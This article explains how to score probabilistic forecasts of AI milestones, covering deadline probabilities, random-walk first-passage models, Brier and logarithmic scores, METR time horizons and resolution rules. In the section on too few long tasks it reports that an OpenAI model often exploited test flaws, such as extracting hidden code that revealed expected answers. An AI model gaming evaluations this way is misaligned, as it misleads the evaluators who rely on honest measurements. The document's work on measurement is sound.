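# Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts of AI Milestones by Their Deadlines

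## What a deadline forecast says, and what scoring it requires

A deadline forecast is a probability that some event will happen on or before a stated date. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often take this form. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance at 35–65% that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Other forecasts give only a number or a date, without a probability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits an estimate from August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September, the best result was 94%. The estimate was too low, but how bad a forecast it was depends on how much probability Todd had given to a result that high, which can't be determined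 from the 32% figure alone.

### A date and a probability

In a hypothetical case, the best AI system at the start of July scores 87% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare systems. One forecaster expects a score of 90% "around the end of next year". Another gives a 70% chance that a system will reach 90% by the end of next year. A system reaches 90% at the end of February, two months after that year ends.

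The second forecaster gave a 70% probability to something that did not happen, and a scoring rule can assign that forecast a score. The first forecaster missed by two months on a wait of twenty, which many people would call a good forecast, but it can't be scored because it contains no probability. "Around" could mean within a month or within a year. Suppose the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 31 December. The chance of arrival at least six months before that date is 2% if the standard deviation is three months and 31% if it is twelve. The chance of arrival by the end of February is 75% with the smaller standard deviation and 57% with the larger. The forecast is consistent with both curves until someone specifies the spread.

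A *milestone* is a stated level of a stated measure of AI capability, here 90% on the benchmark. The *deadline* is the date by which a forecaster predicts AI will or will not have reached the milestone. A *point forecast* is a single value or date without a probability, and a *deadline probability* is the probability that AI reaches the milestone on or before the deadline. The deadline probabilities for all possible deadlines form the *arrival distribution*, a curve that never falls over time, since a milestone reached by June has also been reached by December. Only the second forecaster has given a point on this curve.

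Even when a forecast includes a spread, the scorer has to know whether the stated date is the median (the date with a 50% chance of arrival before it), the mean, or the mode (the single most likely date). Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that leaving this unspecified can let uninformed forecasters outscore an informed one. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process behind the prices and always predicted the true mean, a second always predicted 5, and a third always predicted 0.05. The informed forecaster did best under squared error. Under absolute error, the constant guess of 0.05 came out slightly ahead (0.96 against 0.97), and under relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the constant guess of 5 did best. Absolute error favours the median, which can lie far from the mean in a lopsided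 distribution. Distributions of arrival dates are usually lopsided too, because a milestone can arrive decades late but cannot arrive before today.

This confusion has already occurred with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The year in the title was a mode. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, gave a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence at the time, and by January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with newer medians. If a bare year means its midpoint, as is the project's convention, the median had moved by about two and a half years, but the newspapers' comparison suggests almost three and a half. Some of the articles also implied that the authors had been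 confident of 2027, although a median of 2028 means a less than even chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

Todd remarks that anyone who took company leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That may be a sensible way to read the next such statement, but the range can't supply the missing spread when scoring the leaders, because Todd chose it after seeing the outcomes.

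### When a noisy process first reaches a line

Forecasters can choose a less arbitrary spread by looking at how unevenly the measure has moved in the past. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, do this for the costs of 53 technologies. They consider point forecasts "of limited value" unless very accurate, and want a probability for each possible outcome instead. Their starting model is a *random walk with drift*, in which the change in each period is a constant, the drift, plus independent noise. Each shock permanently shifts the level, so uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. The usual alternative is to draw a trend line and treat the noise as scatter around it. One year's noise then has no effect on the next year's level, and if the line is right, a forecast for ten years ahead is no more uncertain than one for next year. Farmer and Lafond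 found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

A coin is enough to show how such a walk produces a deadline probability. In the invented case, let each quarter bring one new leading system, which scores two points more than the last if the coin falls heads and one point less if it falls tails. The average gain is half a point a quarter. The milestone is three points away and the deadline six quarters off, so a straight line drawn at the average rate reaches 90% exactly at the end of next year. The first forecaster may have reasoned in just this way. Counting all the equally likely sequences of heads and tails gives the following:

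| Quarter | Newest system scores 90% or more | Some system has already scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% |
| 6 | 66% | 70% |

The last column is the arrival distribution. It differs from the middle column because some sequences reach the 90% line and then fall back. For example, two heads followed by two tails put the score at 91% after half a year and at 89% after a year. The time when a process first reaches a given level is its *first-passage time*. In *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, Redner (2022) distinguishes the probability of first reaching a place at a certain time from the probability of being there at that time. Redner gives the example of an investor who buys a stock at $100 and sells it on the first day it reaches $200, whatever the price does afterwards. Milestones work the same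 way, since a result of 90% still counts if a later system scores lower.

After six quarters the probability is 70%, which is the second forecaster's number. The two forecasters may therefore hold exactly the same view of how AI progresses. The first reports when the average path meets the line, and the second reports the chance of having met it by then. The curve reaches 50% after only three quarters. Someone who read the first forecaster's date as a median would assign 50% to the deadline, where the process gives 70%. The gap is large here because the steps are coarse and the noise is large relative to the drift. It shrinks with steadier progress and becomes extreme with no drift. Redner shows that a walk without drift is certain to reach the line eventually and that the typical wait is finite, but that the average wait is infinite, so a forecaster would have no mean arrival date to report.

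### From a probability to a score

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. Lower is better for both of the scores described here. The *Brier score* is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if AI reaches the milestone in time and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if AI reaches the milestone in time and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not.

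| Stated probability | Brier, reached in time | Brier, missed | Logarithmic, reached in time | Logarithmic, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Published scores do not all follow these conventions. The Brier score in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) adds up the squared errors for every outcome, both "yes" and "no", which doubles the figures above, and some authors reverse the sign so that higher is better. A range such as 35–65% cannot be scored without each author's own figure, because if the event happens, 35% earns a Brier score of 0.42 and 65% earns 0.12.

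The second forecaster's score is therefore 0.49. It would be the same if the milestone had arrived ten years late, because a probability for a single deadline doesn't specify what happens after it. Giving credit for a near miss requires more of the forecaster's distribution over arrival dates. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of how well AI systems forecast, collects probabilities for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, on each question drawn from a dataset. Adding up the Brier score over every possible deadline gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the whole distribution.

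Why square the error, when there are simpler rules? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers the most obvious one, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome and higher is better. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. By reporting 100% instead, the same forecaster expects 0.70. The rule pays people to exaggerate. Under the Brier score they cannot gain in this way. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p, the expected score is

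q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on the belief. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting any probability other than the believed one makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.25 from saying 90%. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does equally well. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has its only minimum at p = q. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) mentions the zero–one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, so a forecaster who believes 51% expects the same score from reporting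 99%.

A forecaster who gives exactly the right probability, q, should expect a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 on an even chance, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in an analysis of its questions about AI, gives two reference points, 0.25 for someone who always answers 50% and 0.33 on average for someone who answers at random. Even a forecaster who knew the coin's exact odds would score about 0.49, worse than either reference point, in the 19 of the 64 possible coin sequences above that miss the deadline.

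The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who is certain and wrong receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that some regard the unlimited penalty as a defect, but argues that it is sometimes accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. The choice of score can change who wins. Suppose that nine of ten milestones arrive on time, and that one forecaster gave all ten 99% while another gave them all 80%. The 99% forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.100, but a clearly worse logarithmic score, 0.47 against 0.36. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, so more data would not necessarily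 remove such disagreements. The scorer should therefore name the rule before the results come in.

### The steps in order

Judging a forecast such as "in about a year" takes six steps. Their order matters because someone who already knows the outcome can make any remaining choices to fit it.

1. Fix the target: the measure, the level, the deadline, and the rule for deciding whether a result counts.
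2. Choose a *process model*, the assumed rule by which capability moves over time. The random walk with drift is the simplest serious candidate, though AI progress departs from it in several ways.
3. Estimate the model from data available on the day of the forecast. For a random walk this means the drift and the *volatility*, the standard deviation of the random part of one year's change.
4. Compute the probability that the process first reaches the level on or before the deadline. A forecaster who has already stated a probability does not need this figure, but it makes a useful rival to score alongside.
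5. Score the probability against what happened. Where the forecaster gave only a date and the scorer's model supplied the spread, the score belongs to the two in combination.
6. Judge what the score shows. A 0.49 is what a sound forecast of 70% earns three times in ten, and it is also what a forecaster earns who should have said 20%. Telling these apart takes more than one outcome.

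## Choosing the measure, the target and the rule for what counts

Two people can disagree about whether the forecast "90% on the benchmark by the end of next year" came true if only one of them counts a score that a laboratory obtained in private, or the best of ten attempts. The forecaster also has to choose a scale for the score, which changes the probability that a process model gives to reaching 90% but not whether a system reached it.

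### Percentages and task lengths need different scales

If the best score on a benchmark is 85% and rises by ten points a year, a straight line predicts a score of 95% in one year and an impossible 105% in two. The usual remedy is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Move | Change in points | Logit before | Logit after | Change in logit |
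|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 85% to 95% | 10 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 1.21 |

On the logit scale, the move from 85% to 95% is about three times as long as the move from 50% to 60%. It removes two-thirds of the remaining errors, while the move from 50% to 60% removes a fifth. If a score rose from 50% to 60% in a year and continued to rise steadily in logits, the move from 85% to 95% would take about three years.

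The logit also depends on the highest achievable score. Errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If faulty questions cap the score at 96%, the odds become p / (0.96 − p), and the step from 85% to 95% grows from 1.21 to 2.51 on the logit scale.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. These lengths run from seconds to many hours and have grown roughly exponentially, so it makes sense to put them on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. Going from one hour to two then counts the same as going from eight to 16.

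Equal steps on either scale may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that are equal in the way degrees Celsius are.

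Equal units matter less for settling a forecast than for making one. Whether a system has reached 90% depends only on order, and any relabelling of the scale that preserves order moves the score and the threshold together. The process model needs equal units because a random walk with drift assumes the same average step and the same noise at every level. A forecaster should therefore look for the scale on which past changes vary least with the level.

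### Whose system, and which date

The *frontier* is the best result any AI system has achieved so far, so it can't fall. A milestone is harder to reach if a single laboratory's best system has to reach it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's measure, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released a month later, has a horizon of 5.7 hours. The frontier had therefore already reached a ten-hour milestone when OpenAI's new model was still well short of it.

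A *latent index* tries to capture what many benchmarks have in common. Ho and colleagues fitted one equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since σ is the inverse of the logit, the equation is equivalent to logit(score) = α(C − D). If capability rises linearly, so does the logit of the score on each benchmark, which is one argument for using logits.

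Such an index still works after individual benchmarks have reached their ceilings, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and refitting it with more data can shift every estimate, so it is safer to state the target as a distance between named systems. For example, "as far beyond GPT-5 as GPT-5 is beyond GPT-4" means a gain of 1.05 units, which would take about 1.9 years at the 0.55 units a year that the frontier had been gaining.

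A milestone's date can be the day a system first exists inside a laboratory, the day the public can use it, or the day someone publishes its score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the public frontier in early 2026 at about 12 hours and judged the companies' internal models likely to be at 16 or more. At METR's recent doubling time of 129 days, that gap equals about eight weeks of progress. Counting unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast progress is. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times when METR counted unreleased models, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic had published.

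It is hard for outsiders to check when an AI company reached a milestone internally. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three internal models better than any public model. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Such redacted evidence could rarely settle a public forecast.

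Publication dates have a different problem, since they depend on the evaluator's workload. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it has not rated. On 8 May, METR added a horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview dated April 2026. A forecast that a model would reach at least 16 hours by the end of April would be correct if judged by the model's date but wrong if judged by the publication date. The best compromise seems to be to use the release date and allow a few extra weeks for the score to appear.

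### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR obtains it in five steps.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of January 2026, has 228.
2. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a usable time, an expert estimates one.
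3. The AI system makes about six separate attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. Each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success on a task of length t, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. The fitted h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h.

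If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on two-thirds of one-hour tasks and one-third of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less. The calculation does not use the time the AI takes, which is usually much shorter than the human time.

Metavert gives these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
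|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

A target of "a four-hour horizon" is ambiguous without a success rate, since Claude Opus 4.5 had passed four hours at 50% but even the early Mythos Preview had not passed it at 80%. The field of work also matters, because METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

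### Too few long tasks

The intervals in the table are widest for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a system can do and tasks it can't to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little basis for estimating an upper limit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because in timed conditions people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

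With so few long tasks, each one has a large influence. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. Easy tasks can also distort the result. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its horizon to nine hours. The better results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

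A published horizon above the threshold is weak evidence that the true horizon is also above it. If we treat the interval for Mythos Preview as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 17.4 hours, there is only a 57% chance that its true horizon exceeds 16 hours. A forecast's target has to be the published estimate, because nobody observes the true value.

Even the published estimate can depend on how cheating is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often exploited flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. It considers none of the three a robust measurement.

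METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the updated plot adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. Longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but anyone with an open forecast in the old measure now has to decide which version settles it.

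### What a new version does to an old target

The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shows how much the choice of version can matter. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its original 170 and removed 15. The estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach three hours is wrong under the old version but right under the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

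*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how well the public record supports forecasts of this kind. Costa holds academic posts, works for AIx4All and HCLTech, and declares no financial interest in the organizations discussed. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of the systems have both a public estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to build them) and a METR horizon, so a forecast that derives horizons from growth in compute would have to rely on those seven. METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), so an error in its tasks or timings would affect most of them. These shares describe only the systems Costa selected, which are not a complete list.

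Costa also fitted a line between the two METR versions, using the seven systems rated in both:

log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon).

A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, one doubling in the old version becomes a factor of 2.3 in the new one. Suppose a forecaster had set a target of 16 hours in the old version, when the best system was Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. That model's horizon is 320 minutes in the new version, and applying Costa's slope from there gives an equivalent target of about 23 hours. If the forecaster leaves the target at 16 hours, the milestone becomes easier, and at the new doubling time AI reaches it about two months sooner than it would reach 23 hours.

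The translation is uncertain. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which gives targets from 18 to 28 hours. Costa shows that dropping any one system leaves the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, but two of the seven systems METR listed are early GPT-4 versions with horizons of a few minutes, and when one is removed, the other can still determine the low end of the fitted line. On METR's January figures, which predate a later correction, the slope is 1.26 with all seven systems and 1.03 without both GPT-4 versions, which turns the 16-hour target into about 18 hours. For targets near the frontier, a simple rescaling may therefore be closer to the truth than Costa's slope suggests. Five systems are too few to settle this, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31.

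Corrections can reverse a result even within one version of a measure. In February 2026, METR reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 12 hours on 3 March after fixing a modelling mistake. A 14-hour milestone due by the end of February would have counted as met at the deadline, but the correction a few days later would have changed it to unmet.

### A model resolution rule

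A *resolution rule* states in advance how to decide whether a forecast came true. Its clauses on retries and cost need some explanation.

If a system has an even chance on every question and its attempts are independent, giving it four tries at each raises its score from 50% to 94%. In practice, repeated attempts at the same question tend to have the same result. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks about as long as its time horizon, always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at that last third has an even chance of success, four tries raise the score from 50% to 65%, which is still enough to decide many forecasts.

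The budget can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model. METR estimated the budget up to which each model was more cost-effective than human engineers. These estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, so whether AI "beats" engineers at this task depends on how much it is allowed to spend.

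For the 90% benchmark milestone, a rule might read as follows. The numbers are examples, and a forecaster should fit them to the benchmark.

| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Target | One system scores at least 90.0% on the private questions of version 2. |
| Date | The developer releases the system to the public by the deadline. The score may appear up to 90 days later. |
| Evaluator | The benchmark's maintainer decides the score or, failing that, a second evaluator whom the forecast names. |
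| Version change | Version 2 still counts while anyone can run it. After that, a line fitted to systems with scores on both versions translates the 90% level and gives a 95% range. A best score inside the range voids the question. |
| Withdrawn benchmark | The second evaluator runs the last version. If that is impossible, the question is void unless a system has already qualified. |
| Retries | The system submits one answer per question, with no feedback from the marking. The score is the average of five full runs. |
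| Cost | The system spends at most $10 a question at list prices, including tools and parallel copies. |
| Cheating | An answer obtained by exploiting the test counts as wrong. |
| Corrections | Corrections count if they appear within 90 days of the deadline. |

Voiding a question should be a last resort. Maintainers may retire a benchmark because AI has become too good at it. If every question about a retired benchmark were voided, the record would lose milestones that AI was about to reach, and forecasters who had expected slow progress would look better than they were. Sometimes voiding is necessary, as when AI Digest had to void a question in its 2025 survey of forecasters after the category it covered disappeared.

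## Turning a trend into a probability with a random walk

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will score 14 points above today's best, a somewhat larger gain than the 10 points between OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and its o3, from April 2025. Extending the line puts the date exactly one year away, but it doesn't give the probability that AI will reach the target within nine months, or still fall short after 18.

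A random walk with drift can, given three numbers: the distance to the target (b), the drift (μ) and the volatility (σ). In the example, b is 14 points, μ is 14 points a year, and σ is 5 points for one year's change. The 5 is an assumption, since estimating volatility from a few years of scores is a problem of its own. For a deadline T years away, the deadline probability is

P(T) = Φ((μT − b) / (σ√T)) + exp(2μb/σ²) · Φ(−(b + μT) / (σ√T)).

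Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (Molini, Talkner and colleagues, 2010) gives the formula in mirrored form, for a quantity that falls to zero, such as the water in a melting snowpack.

### Above the line, or there and back

A walk that reaches the line by the deadline either ends above it or touches it earlier and ends below it. The formula adds the probabilities of these two cases.

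The chance of ending above the line can be calculated from the bell curve alone. Over T years, the drift adds μT points on average. The variances of independent changes add, so the standard deviation of the total change is σ√T. After nine months, the average gain is 10.5 points and the standard deviation is 4.3. The line is 3.5 points, or 0.81 standard deviations, above the average endpoint, so the chance of ending above it is 21%.

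To find the chance of touching the line and falling back, we can start with a walk that has no drift. If a path touches the line and ends d points below it, we can flip everything after the first touch, so that each rise becomes an equal fall and each fall an equal rise. The flipped path ends d points above the line, and it is exactly as likely as the original because rises and falls are equally likely without drift. Every path that ends above the line must have crossed it, so each one is the mirror image of one path that touched the line and fell back. Falling back after a touch is therefore as likely as ending above the line, and the chance of having reached the line is twice the chance of ending above it. For a line 14 points away, a volatility of 5 and no drift, the chance of having reached the line is 0.5% after one year.

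The argument works because a random walk's future steps don't depend on its past, so after first touching the line it behaves like a new walk started there. Guéneau (2025), in *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes*, also points out that a walk has stayed below a line exactly when its highest value so far is below the line. For AI, this highest value is the frontier.

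Drift makes rises likelier than falls, which breaks the symmetry. However, it only changes where paths tend to end. Among paths with the same start and the same end, it favours none over the others, just as two sequences of coin tosses with the same number of heads are equally likely however biased the coin is. Of the paths that end d points below the line, the share that touched it earlier is therefore the same with drift as without. The reflection argument gives this share as the height of the driftless bell curve d points above the line, divided by its height d points below:

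share = exp(−2bd / (σ²T)).

In the example, a path that ends the year one point below the line has a 33% chance of having touched it earlier. The chance is 11% for a path that ends two points below and 0.4% for one that ends five points below. The second term of the formula is the average of these chances over all endings below the line, weighted by how likely each ending is with the drift included. This term would be zero if the level could never fall.

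| Deadline | Above the line at the deadline | Reached it earlier, now below | Deadline probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 9 months | 21% | 5% | 26% |
| 12 months | 50% | 7% | 57% |
| 15 months | 73% | 6% | 79% |
| 18 months | 87% | 4% | 91% |
| 24 months | 98% | 1% | 99% |

At 12 months the trend line meets the target exactly, so half of all paths end above it. About one in seven of the other paths reached the target earlier and then dropped back, which brings the share that reach it by the deadline to 57%. Someone who forecasts 50% because the trend meets the target at the deadline is leaving out those earlier crossings.

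How far the result lies above 50% depends on the volatility:

| Volatility | By 9 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3% | 53% | 99.8% |
| 5 points | 26% | 57% | 91% |
| 10 points | 46% | 63% | 82% |

Higher volatility raises the probability of reaching a milestone by an early deadline and lowers the probability of reaching it by a late one. The effect is much larger at nine months than at 12, so a forecaster who is unsure of the volatility can be more confident in the probability for a deadline close to the trend date than for one well before it.

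The formula assumes the level moves continuously. In the coin-toss example, where one quarter's change has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it gives 69% after six quarters, compared with 70% from counting the sequences. After three quarters it gives 44%, compared with 50% from counting. The formula is a good approximation when there are many small steps before the deadline, and a rougher one when there are few.

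A spreadsheet can do the calculation, but the exponential factor can be too large for it to hold. In the example, this factor is about 6.5 million and the Φ it multiplies is about one in 93 million. With a volatility of 0.7 points, the factor would exceed the spreadsheet's limit. Giner and Smyth (2016) avoid this in *statmod*, their package for the statistical language R, by adding logarithms and converting back at the end. They found that older software for the same calculation could not distinguish very small probabilities from zero, or got them wrong by a factor of ten. The package takes a mean, b/μ, and a dispersion, σ²/b², which are 1 and 0.128 in the example.

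### The trend line marks the mean arrival

Statisticians call the resulting arrival distribution the *inverse Gaussian*. The Gaussian, or bell curve, describes the level of the walk at a fixed time, and the inverse Gaussian describes the time at which the walk reaches a fixed level. The probability density of arrival at time t is

g(t) = b / (σ√(2πt³)) · exp(−(b − μt)² / (2σ²t)).

The mean of this distribution is b/μ, the date when the trend line crosses the target. This mean doesn't depend on the volatility. The walk has risen by exactly b points when it reaches the target, and the noise contributes nothing to that rise on average, so the drift multiplied by the mean arrival time must equal b.

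It does affect the spread. Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues (1999), in *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities*, use the same distribution for the time between earthquakes on a fault. In their model, stress builds up at a steady rate with random disturbances until it reaches the level at which the fault slips. They measure the spread with a ratio α, the standard deviation of the waiting time divided by its mean, which works out as

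α = σ / √(bμ).

For the AI milestone, α is 5/14, or 0.36, so the arrival time has a standard deviation of 4.3 months. Ellsworth and colleagues estimated α for 37 series of earthquakes and got values from 0.11 to 0.93, with an average of 0.44. The milestone is therefore a little more predictable than a typical earthquake in their data, if the assumed volatility is right.

The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, which pulls the mean above the median. In the example, the mean arrival time is 12 months, the median 11.3 and the mode 9.9. With a volatility of 10, the median falls to 9.6 months while the mean stays at 12.

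A forecast of "in about a year" could be a mean, a median or a mode. If the volatility is 5 points in every case, the three readings imply different rates of progress:

| "In a year" is the | Implied drift | Trend line crosses after | Probability by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.0 points a year | 12.0 months | 57% |
| Median | 13.1 points a year | 12.8 months | 50% |
| Mode | 11.0 points a year | 15.3 months | 34% |

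If AI misses the target, these probabilities earn Brier scores of 0.32, 0.25 and 0.11. If AI reaches it in time, the order reverses and the scores are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.44. Two scorers could therefore give the same sentence very different scores even if they agree about what happened. The best remedy by far is to ask the forecaster what the date meant. When that is no longer possible, the method behind the date often offers a clue. If the forecast came with a chart of a trend, the date is probably a mean.

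### Reading drift and volatility off two percentiles

A forecaster may give a 50% chance of arrival by one date and a 90% chance by another without mentioning drift or volatility. If the forecaster believes that progress follows something like a random walk with drift, these two dates are enough to calculate both.

The method uses a property that Giner and Smyth describe. Dividing every arrival time by the mean gives another inverse Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a shape that depends only on α. The division doesn't change the ratio of two percentiles, so that ratio also depends only on α.

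| 90th percentile ÷ median | α | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2.08 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 2.59 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 3.17 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Suppose that a forecaster gives the 14-point gain a 50% chance within 12 months and a 90% chance within 24.

1. The ratio of the two dates is 2. In the table it lies between 1.86 and 2.08, which gives an α of about 0.56.
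2. At this α the median is about 0.865 of the mean. The median is one year, so the mean arrival time m is 1/0.865 = 1.16 years, or 13.9 months.
3. The drift is b/m = 14/1.16, or about 12.1 points a year.
4. The volatility is αb/√m, or about 7.4 points.

With these values, the formula gives 50% at 12 months and 90% at 24, as it should. The forecaster expects slightly slower progress than the trend of 14 points a year and much more noise than the 5 points in the running example.

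The last two steps need the distance b. Dates alone can't distinguish a large volatility over a long distance from a small one over a short distance, because rescaling the points leaves every arrival time unchanged. *Neural Diffusion Processes for Physically Interpretable Survival Prediction* (Cristofoletto, Rollo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distribution to predict how long patients survive, and fixes the size of the noise for this reason. A scorer who only wants the arrival distribution can stop at step 2.

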